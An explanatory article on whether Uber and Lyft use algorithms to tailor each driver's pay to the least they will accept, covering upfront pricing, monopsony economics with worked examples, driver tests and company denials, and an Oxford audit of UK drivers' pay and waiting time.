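# Individualized algorithmic pay on gig platforms and what it predicts about AI and workers' bargaining power

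## How ride-hail platforms set pay, and why knowing a worker's limit matters

Individualized pay means paying workers differently for the same job because of what the payer knows or infers about each of them. Employers have always done this to some extent. A manager who suspects that one employee will never leave, for example, may give that employee a smaller raise. Software could do the same for every job, using records of each worker's behaviour. The debate centres on gig platforms, companies whose apps offer workers separate jobs such as a car ride or a grocery delivery. Most of the evidence comes from ride-hail platforms such as Uber and Lyft.

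In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), the law professor Veena Dubal compared the practice to price discrimination, in which a seller charges each customer as much as that customer will probably pay. The equivalent for wages is offering each worker as little as that worker will probably accept. Dubal wrote that firms "perhaps" go that far, and the caution is warranted because Uber denies it and outsiders cannot inspect the formula. Human Rights Watch (2025) examined seven large American gig companies and found that six assign jobs and set pay with algorithms whose rules workers cannot see. A secret formula may still treat every worker alike, though, and much of the argument depends on whether it does.

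### From the rate card to upfront pricing

Uber originally paid its drivers from a rate card, a published schedule with a fixed amount per mile and per minute. Uber (2021) gave the example of a 20-minute, 10-mile trip in San Francisco. The fare was $19.10, made up of a $2.20 base charge, $7.80 for time at 39 cents a minute and $9.10 for distance at 91 cents a mile. Uber kept 25%, or $4.78, and the driver got $14.33 after rounding. Anyone who knew the rates could check the result. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports that the British system worked the same way, with a commission of 20% that Uber later raised to 25%.

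Under this arrangement one calculation fixed both the passenger's price and the driver's pay. Uber took it apart in two steps, several years apart.

In 2016 Uber began quoting passengers a set price before the ride, while still paying drivers at the old distance-based rates. Fortune (2016) reported the complaint of a Los Angeles driver who made $9.31 on a ride priced at $18.08, when a 25% commission would have left $13.56. Fortune (2017) reported that the new system also sometimes charged riders less than the standard fare without changing the driver's pay. The platform kept whatever remained after paying the driver, so its take rate, the share of the fare it keeps, now varied from trip to trip.

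In California, Uber left this halfway stage and then returned to it. In 2020 it stopped quoting riders there a firm price and let drivers set a multiplier on their own fares, which is about as close as ride-hail drivers have come to setting their own price. It withdrew both changes in April 2021. According to Uber, 80% of riders matched with a driver who asked for more than the standard fare had declined and not requested another ride. After the withdrawal, drivers' take-home rates per mile and minute stayed the same, but Uber redefined its fee as what the rider pays minus what the driver earns.

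The second step removed the rate card for drivers too. In 2021, Uber began testing Upfront Fares in some American cities. Under this system, an algorithm sets the rider's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, and the driver sees the offer in advance. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reported that the system had reached 24 American cities by March 2022. London followed in early 2023. Uber's *More transparency with Upfront Fares* (2025) announced a further American expansion and told drivers that the company would no longer post time and distance rates, since they would see the fare on every request anyway.

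The inputs to the offer are known only in outline. Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained* groups them under trip details, real-time demand and historic data. They include the length of the trip, the traffic, how busy the destination is and how likely the driver is to find another passenger there quickly. Binns and colleagues add the probability that the driver or the passenger will cancel, along with other factors that Uber has not disclosed. The cancellation probability is ambiguous, because a company could estimate it from the trip alone or from one driver's record.

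There is a reasonable case for dropping the rate card. A rate card pays the same for ten miles to a busy airport as for ten miles to a suburb from which the driver will return empty, and a formula that accounts for the destination can correct for that. Drivers had also long asked to see the fare and destination before accepting a trip, which most could not do under the old system. An Uber spokesperson told The Markup that the change would involve some "balancing", with less pay for long trips and more for short ones.

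Drivers lost a way to check their pay. Sam Vance, a full-time driver in Columbus, Ohio, used to expect about a dollar a mile. Under the new system, he received $14 for a 20.9-mile trip, rather than about $21, while the customer paid $30. Uber replied that Vance's trips were not necessarily representative, and they may not have been. But without a published rate, nobody outside the company could tell whether $14 was the going price for that trip at that hour, an error, or a price set specifically for Vance.

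### What each side can see

According to Uber's privacy notice for drivers, last updated in August 2026, the data the company records include a driver's precise location, earnings, acceptance and cancellation rates, harsh braking and the app pages the driver views. The notice lists account, location and trip data as inputs for calculating fares, but these categories are too broad to show whether a driver's acceptance rate can affect the offers that driver receives.

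Acceptances and refusals are the valuable part of this record, because each answer narrows down the driver's limit. If a driver turns down $10 for a trip and accepts $13 for a similar one, the lowest pay they will accept lies between the two, and their answer to an offer of $11.50 would halve that range. The limit can also shift, since the same driver may want more at midnight, in heavy rain, or for a trip away from home. But a company with records of many thousands of drivers can estimate how much these conditions matter and apply the estimate to a new driver it has barely observed.

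The driver sees one offer at a time, with the pay, destination, time and distance, and has a few seconds to answer it. Sometimes the driver doesn't have time to read it all. Uber's Trip Radar shows one trip to several drivers and gives it to whoever accepts first, and Vance told The Markup that this usually left "a second or two". The driver does not see what the platform offered anyone else for the same trip, or what it would have paid if the driver had held out for more.

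How much drivers can learn about what passengers pay varies by country. Vance's American trip records showed what the customer had paid. Binns and colleagues report that British drivers cannot find the passenger's fare in the app and that Uber bars them from asking for it. Since December 2024, Uber has given them a weekly average take rate, but no breakdown by trip. Zamir Dreni, a London driver and union officer, told the trade magazine Computer Weekly in 2024 that a passenger had paid £67 for a trip that earned him £31. He knew the fare only because the passenger mentioned it.

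None of this shows that a platform uses its records to find out how little each driver will accept. Amos Toh, then a researcher at Human Rights Watch, told The Markup in 2022 that an undisclosed algorithm could learn the lowest rate a driver would accept, but added, "We don't have any evidence that Uber is doing this." Toh complained that secrecy made this impossible to check.

### Pay that varies with the moment and pay that varies with the person

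Dynamic pay changes with time, place and demand but is the same for every worker offered that job at that moment. Surge pay is a familiar example. When ride requests exceed available drivers in part of a city, Uber's map shows an added amount there, say $3, and any driver who takes a trip from that area at that time gets the same amount.

The closest thing to a documented example of individualized pay is still an allegation. In September 2026, drivers from across Europe filed a collective claim against Uber in Amsterdam. According to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*, they say the company has offered the same job to different people at different rates. They also say it offers less for a return journey after a long trip, calculating that nobody wants to drive home empty. The lower return offer would be dynamic pay if every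 driver at the far end got it, but individualized pay if only drivers who had just come from the other city did, because the platform would be using what it knows about them. Uber rejects the claim and denies that it adjusts a trip's price to an individual driver's behaviour.

Existing labels do little to distinguish the two. Uber calls upfront pricing "dynamic pricing" in Britain, which leaves unclear whether the pay is dynamic in the sense used here. Dubal's definition of algorithmic wage discrimination covers hourly pay that varies with location, supply and demand as well as individual behaviour. It also covers the allocation of work, since a driver's hourly earnings depend heavily on which jobs arrive. The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout, whose scheme Dubal discusses, puts demand-based "dynamic labor pricing" in a separate category. Dubal's wide definition suits a study of how unpredictable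 pay feels to workers, but Teachout's separation is more useful for the narrower question of whether a company profits from knowing a worker's limit.

Different offers to two drivers for the same passenger do not prove that the platform is personalizing pay. According to Uber, the request with the longest pickup in an area gets a higher fare. A driver who is farther away may therefore be offered more because the job is longer. A fair comparison has to use offers made at the same moment and with the same pickup distance.

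Uber's own statements have added to the confusion. On an earnings call in February 2024, its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, described a move from flat rates to "point estimates for every single trip based on the driver" (Insider Monkey, *Uber Technologies, Inc. (NYSE:UBER) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*). He also spoke of aiming different trips at different drivers according to their preferences or behaviour. Asked about the remark, Uber told Computer Weekly that it concerned drivers' preferences, not individual prices (*Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses ‘behavioural patterns’*). A year earlier, the company had denied that acceptance rates, total earnings or past trips affect fares.

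The denial is coherent, because a platform can use personal data to decide which worker is offered which job and still pay the same amount to whoever takes it. But Khosrowshahi's phrase fits that reading awkwardly, since a "point estimate" of a fare "based on the driver" sounds like a price. Uber's written pledge not to personalize prices does not resolve the matter, because it covers consumers but not drivers' pay.

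### Monopsony power and the markdown

In labour economics, a worker's reservation wage is the lowest pay at which they will accept a given job. For a driver, it has to cover fuel and wear on the car, and it depends on what else the driver could be doing and how badly they need the money. Someone with rent due tomorrow may accept less than another driver who likes the work just as much. Unpaid waiting can also lower a driver's reservation wage. Uber pays British drivers for the trip and the drive to the pickup but not for standby time, when they are logged in without a job, so a driver who refuses an offer may go back to earning nothing.

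Worker surplus is pay received minus the reservation wage, summed over workers. A driver who would accept as little as $8 for a trip and gets $12 has a surplus of $4. This surplus makes the job better than the alternative, and bargaining power in this setting is largely the ability to keep it.

An employer has monopsony power if it can pay workers less than their output is worth without losing all of them. "Monopsony" means a single buyer, but an employer with rivals can have some of this power if switching to a rival takes workers time or trouble. The markdown is the gap between what a worker's output is worth to the employer and what the worker is paid.

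Its size follows from a short calculation. Suppose a firm pays everyone one wage *w*, each worker's output is worth *v*, and *L*(*w*) people will work at that wage. The firm's profit is (*v* − *w*) × *L*(*w*). A slightly higher wage attracts more workers, each of whom brings in *v* − *w*, but the firm must then give the raise to everybody it already employs. Profit is highest where the gain and the cost balance:

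(*v* − *w*) × *L*′(*w*) = *L*(*w*)

Here *L*′(*w*) is the number of extra workers per extra dollar of pay. Now let *e* be the labour supply elasticity facing the firm, meaning the percentage by which its workforce grows when it raises pay by 1%. In symbols, *e* = *w* × *L*′(*w*) / *L*(*w*). Putting this into the equation above gives (*v* − *w*) / *w* = 1 / *e*, which rearranges to:

**wage / value of output = *e* / (1 + *e*)**

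With *e* = 4, a firm that cuts pay by 1% loses about 4% of its workers, and a worker gets 4/5, or 80%, of what their output is worth. If an hour's work is worth $20 to the firm, it pays $16 and the markdown is $4. With *e* = 1, the worker gets half. The share approaches 100% as *e* grows very large, because workers will leave over very small pay cuts. *e* is the elasticity facing the individual firm, so a driver who switches apps counts as lost to the first company, even though they still work as a driver.

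The derivation depends on the firm paying everyone the same wage. That rule makes hiring an extra worker expensive, because the firm must also give its other workers the raise that attracts the newcomer. It also protects workers with low limits, who get the same wage the firm needs to pay more reluctant workers. A firm that can set each worker's pay separately doesn't have to follow this rule.

### Five drivers and a $19 trip

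Suppose five drivers have reservation wages of $8, $10, $12, $14 and $16. The platform has one trip for each driver, and each trip is worth $19 to the platform.

If the platform must offer every driver the same rate, it profits most at $12. Three drivers accept, each leaving the platform $7, for a profit of $21. At $8, one driver accepts and the profit is $11. At $10, two accept and it is $18. At $14, four accept but the profit is only $20, and at $16 it falls to $15. At the $12 rate, the first driver has a surplus of $4, the second $2 and the third nothing, for a total of $6.

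The fourth driver stays at home, despite being willing to do a $19 trip for $14. Hiring this driver would earn the platform $5 on the trip, but it would have to pay the first three drivers $2 more each, a total of $6.

Suppose the platform can now tell the two drivers with the lowest limits from the other three, but cannot tell drivers apart within either group. Its best offers are $10 to the first group and $14 to the second. Four drivers work, and profit rises to $28. Worker surplus falls to $4. Pay drops from $12 to $10 for the first two drivers but rises from $12 to $14 for the third. Individualized pay can therefore raise some drivers' pay, and a driver who reports doing better under it may be right.

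In the final case, the platform knows every driver's limit and offers each one exactly their reservation wage. All five accept, profit reaches $35, and worker surplus is zero, meaning that no driver is better off than if the offer had never come. Economists call this first-degree, or perfect, wage discrimination.

| What the platform knows | Offers | Drivers working | Average pay per trip | Platform profit | Worker surplus | Total gain |
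|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | $12 to all | 3 | $12 | $21 | $6 | $27 |
| Who the two cheapest are | $10 or $14 | 4 | $12 | $28 | $4 | $32 |
| Every driver's limit | $8, $10, $12, $14, $16 | 5 | $12 | $35 | $0 | $35 |

A stable average does not show that workers have lost nothing. Average pay per trip is $12 in every row, so a company could truthfully report that average pay had held steady, that more drivers were working and that it was paying out two-thirds more in total ($60 instead of $36), even though its drivers had lost their entire surplus. The average is the same in every row because the five limits are evenly spaced, and with other numbers it could rise or fall.

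The same goes for the average take rate. If the $19 is the passenger's fare, the platform keeps about 37% of fares in every row. Uber answered the European claim, the Irish Examiner reports, by saying that its percentage "has remained relatively flat". Even if that is correct, it doesn't show whether pay is individualized. A rising take rate doesn't show it either. The transport analyst Hubert Horan, quoted in Computer Weekly, calculated that Uber's share of gross revenue rose from 21% in late 2021 to 28% in early 2023, and attributed the rise partly to payments tailored to individual drivers, but a uniform cut in drivers' pay would have produced the same increase.

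The last column is the best argument for individualized pay. Total gains rise from $27 to $35 because worthwhile trips that a single rate ruled out now take place. Someone who cares only about the total should prefer the bottom row. But the drivers' share falls from $6 to nothing, and the fourth and fifth drivers, who now have work, are paid only their limits. Perfect discrimination is also not the only way to reach $35. If enough buyers competed to bid pay up to $19, the same five drivers would work and the increase would go to them.

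No platform knows every worker's limit, so the middle row is more realistic. In that row, rough sorting earns the platform half of what perfect knowledge would add. *Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services* (2025) describes an algorithm that chooses what to offer gig workers by estimating how likely they are to accept. In simulations with identical workers, it beat two simpler pay policies by 2.5% to 7.5%. When the workers belonged to groups with different preferences and the algorithm treated them as one group, its performance dropped significantly. The simulated workers behaved as the model assumed, so the result is evidence that platforms have a motive to sort workers, but not that any company does.

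The five-driver sums also depend on four assumptions. There is only one buyer, so drivers cannot compare its offer with a rival's. No legal pay floor limits how low the offer can go. Drivers can only accept or refuse, so nobody can answer $10 with a request for $13. Finally, drivers accept any offer at or above their limit, even though a driver who knew that the platform was learning from refusals might turn down a decent offer to make their limit seem higher.

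Platforms can influence how much a driver loses by such a bluff. In May 2021 Uber began showing California drivers the fare and destination in advance only if they had accepted at least five of their last ten requests. Uber said it made the change because pickup times had risen 56%, a reason unrelated to bluffing. But drivers who refused too often, for whatever reason, had to judge the next requests without knowing the fare.

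## What drivers report, test and try

The fullest record of how drivers experience algorithmic pay comes from Veena Dubal, who spent more than eight years among Uber and Lyft drivers, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area. Dubal began in 2014, after the first protest outside Uber's headquarters, and spent thousands of hours at drivers' meetings and protests and on their group calls and text threads. These drivers were already organizing against the companies, and Dubal spoke at hearings at their request. Her work is good evidence of what such drivers go through and how they explain it, but not of how common their experiences are.

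Dubal defines algorithmic wage discrimination in terms of hourly pay for broadly similar work, so her definition includes some differences that have nothing to do with a worker's limit. She discusses a study, co-written by Uber's chief economist Jonathan Hall, in which women made about 7% less than men, although neither the pay formula nor dispatch (the platform's decision about who gets which trip) took account of gender. Hall and his co-authors attribute the gap to driving speed, experience on the platform, and differences in surge pay and waiting time. Dubal blames Uber's pay structure and counts the gap as algorithmic wage discrimination. But a fast driver on a fixed mileage rate will earn more per hour than a slow one even if the company knows nothing about either of them, so the gap is not evidence of individualized pay.

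### Bonuses, surges and the casino

Most of the interviews took place before autumn 2022, while Uber still paid California drivers from a rate card. Even then, drivers could not predict how many trips they would get, or how much surges and bonuses would add.

The bonuses come closest to individualized pay. In a "quest", Uber promises a driver perhaps $50 to $200 for completing 100 rides in a week. Nicole Moore, a Lyft driver and a leader of the California group Rideshare Drivers United, told Dubal that some drivers get no quest and others get different amounts, so two drivers could earn different pay for the same number of rides. This may not be individualized pay, since Uber could be assigning the amounts at random.

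Drivers also suspected Uber of holding back rides to avoid paying bonuses. One driver, Domingo, had finished 95 of the 96 rides he needed for a $100 bonus, then waited 45 minutes for the last one, at ten at night in a busy area. He thought the app was passing him over for drivers further from their bonuses, but said he had no way to verify it. The same complaint came up 28 times in Dubal's interviews and notes between 2020 and 2022. Competition among drivers could also explain the long waits. If many drivers are chasing bonuses that expire at the same time, more of them are on the road and each waits longer. Drivers are also more likely to remember a long wait before the 96th ride than one before the 40th. Only Uber's dispatch records could show whether the app held back rides from drivers close to a bonus.

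Drivers were most suspicious of surges. Derrick, who often worked San Francisco airport, had seen the map show triple fares there, only for the surge to vanish once the waiting lot filled up. He stopped responding to it. Other drivers ran group texts to warn each other off "fake" surges. But dynamic pay is supposed to fall when enough drivers arrive, so Derrick's story is as consistent with a normal surge as with a trick. Another driver, Ben, made the more serious claim that drivers in the same place see different surge amounts. If Ben is right, even surge pay, the standard example of dynamic pay, differs from person to person.

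Many drivers compared all this to gambling. Moore spoke of "casino mechanics", in which one good ride a week keeps a driver from quitting. A Houston driver told Human Rights Watch (2025) that the companies "are like puppet masters". In 2025 two labour groups, PowerSwitch Action and Gig Workers Rising, surveyed 2,552 Uber drivers. According to San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*, 78% of them said that the work feels like gambling and that the occasional good fare keeps them going. The groups recruited through Facebook advertisements and accepted American residents who had driven at least ten hours a week for three months and could answer some questions about the job. Uber objected that the sample did not adequately account for part-timers, who it says are most of its drivers. That criticism is fair, because the ten-hour minimum excludes the most casual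 drivers. People with a grievance are probably also more likely to answer such an advertisement.

Income like this is also hard to add up. Rideshare Drivers United and the National Equity Atlas, a research project, collected data from 55 California drivers over six weeks in late 2021 and calculated average earnings of $6.20 an hour after expenses and lost benefits. Moore told Dubal that when she presented the result to 65 drivers, nobody believed it until they went through the numbers together. Uber (2023) gave investors a national figure of about $33 per utilized hour, which counts only time spent driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger. At that rate, a driver who is busy half the time would make $16.50 per logged-in hour, before paying for fuel and the car. The two figures therefore conflict less than they seem to, and drivers see neither of them on the screen.

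### Phones on one table

Drivers could check whether the app was treating them differently by putting their phones side by side. NHPR's *When your boss is an algorithm* (2023) describes a 2023 video in which two brothers opened their Uber apps in the same room. The app showed them nearly identical jobs but offered one brother slightly more. NHPR doesn't say how many offers there were or how large the gap was, so the video is best treated as a demonstration.

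More Perfect Union, a pro-labour media organization, ran the best-known test in autumn 2024 with the driver website The Rideshare Guy. In *Here's What Happened When We Put 7 Uber Drivers In the Same Room*, Gardner describes how seven drivers met in West Hollywood, laid their phones on a table and noted each ride that appeared on more than one phone. This kept the place and the passenger's trip the same, and the time roughly the same. The drivers also refreshed their apps to control for factors that the companies had said could affect fares.

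| | Uber | Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| Length of test | About 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Shared rides compared | 46 | 32 |
| Rides with different pay offers | 29 (63%) | 31 (97%) |
| Average gap | $0.12 | $1.54 |

Moore (2024), in *The Game is Rigged*, used the 63% figure to argue that Uber and Lyft tailor pay to find the "lowest bidder". The 12-cent gap fits that argument less well. In the earlier five-driver example, a platform that sorted drivers only roughly still set its two offers $4 apart, so one trying to find each driver's limit should produce gaps of dollars, at least sometimes. Sergio Avedian of The Rideshare Guy replied that pennies matter across 2.7 billion trips a quarter. A penny on each trip would come to $27 million, less than 0.1% of the roughly $35 billion in quarterly bookings that Khosrowshahi cited in late 2023. The gap between two offers also doesn't measure what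 the platform saved, because one driver may have got more than a uniform rate would have paid.

Gardner also reports that Uber's gap was 7 cents when two drivers' offers differed and 15 cents when more than three did. Chance would also produce this increase. If each phone's offer contained a small, normally distributed random error, the gap between the highest and lowest of five offers would average about twice the gap between two. It would be stronger evidence of individualized pay if the same driver repeatedly got the lowest offer, but Gardner gives no driver-by-driver results.

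Such errors could come from the measured distance to the passenger, which affects a driver's pay. Uber has said that GPS can make adjacent phones appear up to 32 feet apart. At the old San Francisco rates of 91 cents a mile and 39 cents a minute, and a speed of 20 miles an hour, 32 feet of driving is worth about a cent. Uber's 12-cent gap would require a difference of about 300 feet, which could happen if an error put one phone on the wrong side of a divided road. Lyft's $1.54 gap would require about three-quarters of a mile. The current formulas may value distance differently, but GPS error seems a plausible explanation for Uber's gap and a poor one for Lyft's.

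Timing could matter more. If an app passes an unaccepted ride from one driver to the next, the seventh driver sees it some seconds after the first, and the company may have raised the offer because the passenger is still waiting. An increase like that would be dynamic pay. Bonuses are another possible cause. Uber told NPR that it pays drivers of electric vehicles an extra $1 a ride, and a bonus of that size on a few phones could account for much of a gap like Lyft's. The company might also vary offers at random to learn how pay affects acceptance. Random variation uses nothing about the driver, so it isn't individualized pay, but it is how a company would collect the data to individualize pay.

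A larger test of passengers' prices ran into the same difficulties. For Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026), 174 volunteers checked fares on Uber and Lyft, and the median gap between the lowest and highest groups of prices on a route was 42.4%. The figure was first published as 49.8%, but fell after Uber pointed out mistakes and Consumer Reports removed five prices from one volunteer who had accidentally set the app to reserved rides. If one person's settings can change the median of 30 routes that much, an hour-long test with seven drivers is weak evidence. Consumer Reports did not dispute the companies' claim that they don't personalize passengers' base fares, but it questioned whether market conditions alone could explain the differences.

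The phone tests show that drivers cannot assume their colleagues see the same offer. But to show that a driver's history causes the difference, a test would have to vary that history. For example, half the drivers, chosen at random, could refuse every low-paying trip for a month while the other half accepted them. All the drivers would then compare the offers on their phones.

### What Uber and Lyft deny

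Uber gave its broadest denial to NPR in April 2023. It said that it does not use acceptance rates, total earnings, past trips, race or ethnicity to set fares, and that it "does not personalize fares to individual drivers". If that is true, Uber does not cut a driver's fare because that driver has accepted low-paying trips before.

However, the statement is about fares, and Uber pays quests and other promotions separately. The company could offer a bigger bonus to a driver who seems about to quit without contradicting the statement. The denial also doesn't cover dispatch, so a driver's record could still affect which trips they are offered. It doesn't mention groups of drivers either, whereas Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) rules out the use of customer segments in passengers' prices.

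Lyft told NPR that Dubal's paper was "biased" and relied on cherry-picked data and debunked anecdotes, but the company did not say how it sets pay. The charge of bias has some merit, because the drivers Dubal studied were not a representative group. They can still be right about what happened to them, though. Dubal's objection and her call for a ban also rest on the unpredictability of pay and on what companies could do, so they do not depend on proof that pay tracks each worker's limit.

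In November 2023, seven months after Uber's denial, chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi described the system to investors when asked about the company's growing advantages. He said Uber's size was no help when it paid by time and distance, because anyone can multiply miles by a rate. With upfront pricing, he said, Uber could "price up that trip and match it to a particular driver" using more data than any competitor, and its software learns which trips drivers accept, refuse and cancel.

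Critics can read this as an admission, but it also fits a company that sets the price first and then chooses the driver. The part about acceptances is more informative. A model trained on all drivers' answers can estimate that, say, 60% of nearby drivers will take an airport run at $12 without looking up any one driver's record, which is compatible with the April denial. The platform in the five-driver example needs the same kind of estimate to choose its most profitable single rate. The remark is therefore good evidence that Uber uses refusals to set pay, but weak evidence that it sets pay driver by driver. The following February, in comments that Insider Monkey transcribed, Khosrowshahi spoke of offering a trip "at the right price to the right driver", which is harder to reconcile with the denial.

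### Refusing, comparing notes and logging off

The simplest way for a driver to push back is to refuse low offers. Uber made this easier in some California cities in September 2022, when it told drivers there that they would see the fare and destination whatever their acceptance rate. Before that, they had to accept five in ten offers to see this information. But a driver who refuses an offer has to wait for another. One who averages $20 an hour and turns down a $10 trip in the hope of a $13 one comes out ahead only if the better trip arrives within nine minutes.

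Some drivers believe that the app also punishes refusal. In the Facebook-recruited survey, 73% of those who had declined low fares said that the app then sent them fewer rides or kept sending low ones. But an app that ignored refusals could also keep sending low fares. Uber told San Francisco Public Press that it does not punish drivers for declining. Refusals do reveal drivers' preferences, though. Kala (2025), for example, infers them from rejection rates. In CBS News' *How companies get inside gig workers' heads with "algorithmic wage discrimination"*, Dubal described what workers lose when companies learn those preferences. Normally, she said, "I know what I am willing to accept, and my employer doesn't know."

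Multi-apping, or working on two or more platforms at once, gives a driver a better alternative to a low offer than waiting unpaid. A driver who would otherwise take a trip for $8 has no reason to accept less than $11 if a rival app is offering $11 for a similar one. But the two offers have to arrive within seconds of each other, and there is usually only one rival to try because Uber and Lyft together have about 95% of the American market. Some of the drivers Dubal studied used a second app to check whether a surge reflected real demand.

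Drivers also share information about their pay. After Uber moved Ontario to upfront pay in October 2024, the Rideshare Drivers Association of Ontario's *AI-Driven Pricing and Pay is Bad for Drivers and Customers* (2024) used drivers' screenshots as evidence of the change's effects. Shared screenshots can mislead, because drivers like to post their best trips. Adil, a Syrian refugee in Dubal's study, took out a loan for a car after friends showed him what they were earning. When Dubal interviewed him, he was close to losing the car but was still driving because he thought the others must have worked out something he hadn't.

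Drivers could in principle achieve more by acting together. If enough of them log off at once, a formula that responds to shortages should raise its offers. A witness told Canada's parliament in December 2024 that drivers had "banded together" to refuse low pay, that pay had then begun to "creep up", and that short trips now paid a dollar more (openparliament.ca (2024)). This is the closest evidence to a measured effect, but it includes no count of drivers and no comparison with places where nobody refused. Uber had also said, when it introduced upfront pricing in the United States, that short trips would pay more. The extra dollar may have come from the new formula, or from many drivers separately ignoring trips that weren't worth taking.

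Any such pact is fragile, because a driver who breaks it collects the higher pay the others created. Private offers make it more fragile. Suppose the five drivers from the earlier example agree to refuse anything under $15. A platform with a single published rate can tempt one of them with $14 only by offering $14 to everybody. With private offers, it can show $14 to one driver and $12 to the rest, who will not find out. Nobody has shown that a platform does this, but drivers have no way to rule it out if they cannot see each other's offers.

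Strikers also have to agree on what to demand. With a rate card, all drivers can dispute the same rates. Under upfront pricing, one driver may be angry about airport trips and another about a missing quest, while a third may be earning well that month and suspect that the others don't know how to use the app. Dubal found that such differences set drivers against each other. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, also argues that this kind of pay weakens workers' ability to bargain collectively. Moore's answer is to demand the return of the rate card and the right to bargain over it.

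## The audit of 258 Uber drivers in the United Kingdom

Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford analysed records of more than 1.5 million trips that 258 British Uber drivers made between 2016 and 2024. The records covered years rather than the single moment captured by a phone test or a screenshot, so the team could study what changed after upfront pricing reached London in early 2023 and the rest of the country by that summer. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain the data companies hold on them.

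The audit is the best evidence so far on how British drivers' pay, waiting time and share of the fare changed. It is much weaker evidence of individualized pay, because the researchers did not compare what two drivers were offered for the same trip.

### Rebuilding pay from Uber's files

Data protection law lets people in Britain demand a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, and the drivers authorized Worker Info Exchange to request theirs. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, about 35 of them spreadsheets. Drivers and union organizers helped the researchers work out what the columns meant. Because the files came from Uber's systems, drivers could not pick out their best or worst trips, as they can with screenshots.

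To calculate hourly pay, the team added up everything Uber paid a driver in a week, subtracted what it charged the driver, and divided the result by the hours worked. Some payments cover more than a week, which can distort a single week's figure but should matter little over many weeks and drivers. The team did not deduct fuel, insurance or the cost of the car.

The passenger's fare was harder to recover. Uber's files had no trip number linking a payment to a journey, so the researchers matched the two by time. They could check the matches for trips before February 2022, because the files listed both the fare and Uber's commission, and the commission always came to the advertised 20% or, later, 25% of the fare. Then the commission entries disappeared and the fare column stopped showing what the passenger had paid, at a time when Uber was changing its payment arrangements, partly to comply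 with a court ruling. The researchers confirmed with drivers and customers that the column went back to showing the passenger's fare in February 2023.

The take rate is therefore missing for the year before Uber introduced upfront pricing. That year may also be a poor baseline. According to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, which recruits drivers for the Amsterdam claim, Uber began fixing prices before each trip in 2020 and made its British commission variable in 2022. If so, some of the change was already under way, and comparing 2022 with 2023 misses part of it.

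### Two ways to count an hour

Hourly pay depends heavily on whether waiting, or standby time, counts as work. Uber counts only the drive to the pickup and the trip itself. An employment tribunal that heard drivers' claims for the minimum wage and paid leave found that they were working whenever they had the app on, were in the area where they could use it, and were ready and willing to accept trips. The UK Supreme Court (2021) upheld that finding. When the researchers showed 15 drivers a graph with both measures, the drivers called the tribunal's version "the real line".

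Uber had argued that waiting drivers were under no obligation to it because they could refuse any trip. According to the judgment, published by The National Archives, Uber logged off drivers who refused too many trips and kept them from logging back on for ten minutes. The court accepted that this was a penalty for failing to take a minimum amount of work.

The court was less sure whether drivers are working while they wait on two apps at once, and said this would depend on the facts. It had seen no evidence that Uber's London drivers could do this in 2016, when the tribunal heard the case. *The human price of dynamic pay*, Tim Sharp's report for the TUC, cites a January 2025 tribunal ruling that drivers for Addison Lee, a British car and courier company, are working whenever they are logged on.

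Multi-apping also affects the audit's figures, because Uber's files do not show what a driver earned from a rival while logged in to Uber. If more drivers began using a second app after 2022, some of the time that looks like unpaid waiting for Uber may have been paid work for another platform.

Binns and colleagues give these averages, before drivers' costs and adjusted for inflation:

| Hourly pay | Year before the change | Year after | Fall |
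|---|---|---|---|
| Counting standby time | £22.20 | £19.06 | 14% |
| Not counting standby time | £37.01 | £35.91 | 3% |

Dividing the first row by the second gives utilization, the share of logged-in time that drivers spent on a trip or on the way to one. It fell from about 60% to 53%. If drivers had still made £37.01 for each busy hour but had been busy only 53% of the time, they would have made £19.64 per logged-in hour. So longer waits account for about £2.56 of the £3.14 fall, or four-fifths, and lower pay while driving accounts for the rest.

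This makes it harder to blame the pay formula alone. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had brought in many new drivers (one said 10,000), and extra drivers would lengthen everyone's wait under any formula. Upfront pricing could still be partly responsible if it raised fares and put passengers off. Binns and colleagues report that British passengers paid more after the change, whereas in the United States fares fell after Uber made a similar change in 2022.

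Uber also has little reason to keep waits short, because standby time costs it almost nothing and a larger pool of idle drivers means faster pickups. The researchers found that standby time had risen by more than an hour a week since 2022, and in most months since 2023 drivers spent longer waiting than carrying passengers. The hourly pay figures imply a bigger increase for frequent drivers. A driver with 20 busy hours a week would have gone from waiting about 13 hours to waiting nearly 18.

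The inflation measure matters for the smaller fall. The researchers used the Retail Prices Index, which was rising about two percentage points faster than Britain's main consumer price index. With the consumer index, the fall would be about 12% if standby time is counted, but only about 1% if it isn't. In cash terms, pay per busy hour went up.

### How a stable share can hide a bigger cut

Uber had told the BBC that its share of fares had been stable for years. The audit partly supports this. Drivers' mean share of the fare was still 75% after the change, but the median fell to 71%, and only 46% of drivers averaged 75% or more.

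The mean and median differ because drivers' share of the fare began to vary between trips. Under the old commission, every driver got 75% of every fare. Afterwards, drivers often got between 50% and 60%, and sometimes less than half. On other trips, Uber paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Those trips pull up the mean but barely affect the median. The University of Oxford's *Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025) reported that Uber's commission had risen from around 25% to 29%, which is true only of the median.

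Neither figure shows how much of the passengers' money Uber keeps in total. Suppose a driver completes two trips in an hour, with fares of £10 and £30. Under the old system the driver gets 75% of each fare, while under the new one the driver gets 90% of the £10 fare and 60% of the £30 fare.

| | Driver's pay, old system | Driver's pay, new system |
|---|---|---|
| £10 trip | £7.50 (75%) | £9.00 (90%) |
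| £30 trip | £22.50 (75%) | £18.00 (60%) |
| Driver's total | £30.00 | £27.00 |
| Uber's total | £10.00 | £13.00 |
| Average of the driver's two shares | 75% | 75% |
| Driver's share of all the money | 75% | 67.5% |

The average share has not changed, but Uber makes 30% more from the same passengers and the driver makes 10% less. This is possible because the average gives both trips equal weight, although the second fare is three times the first.

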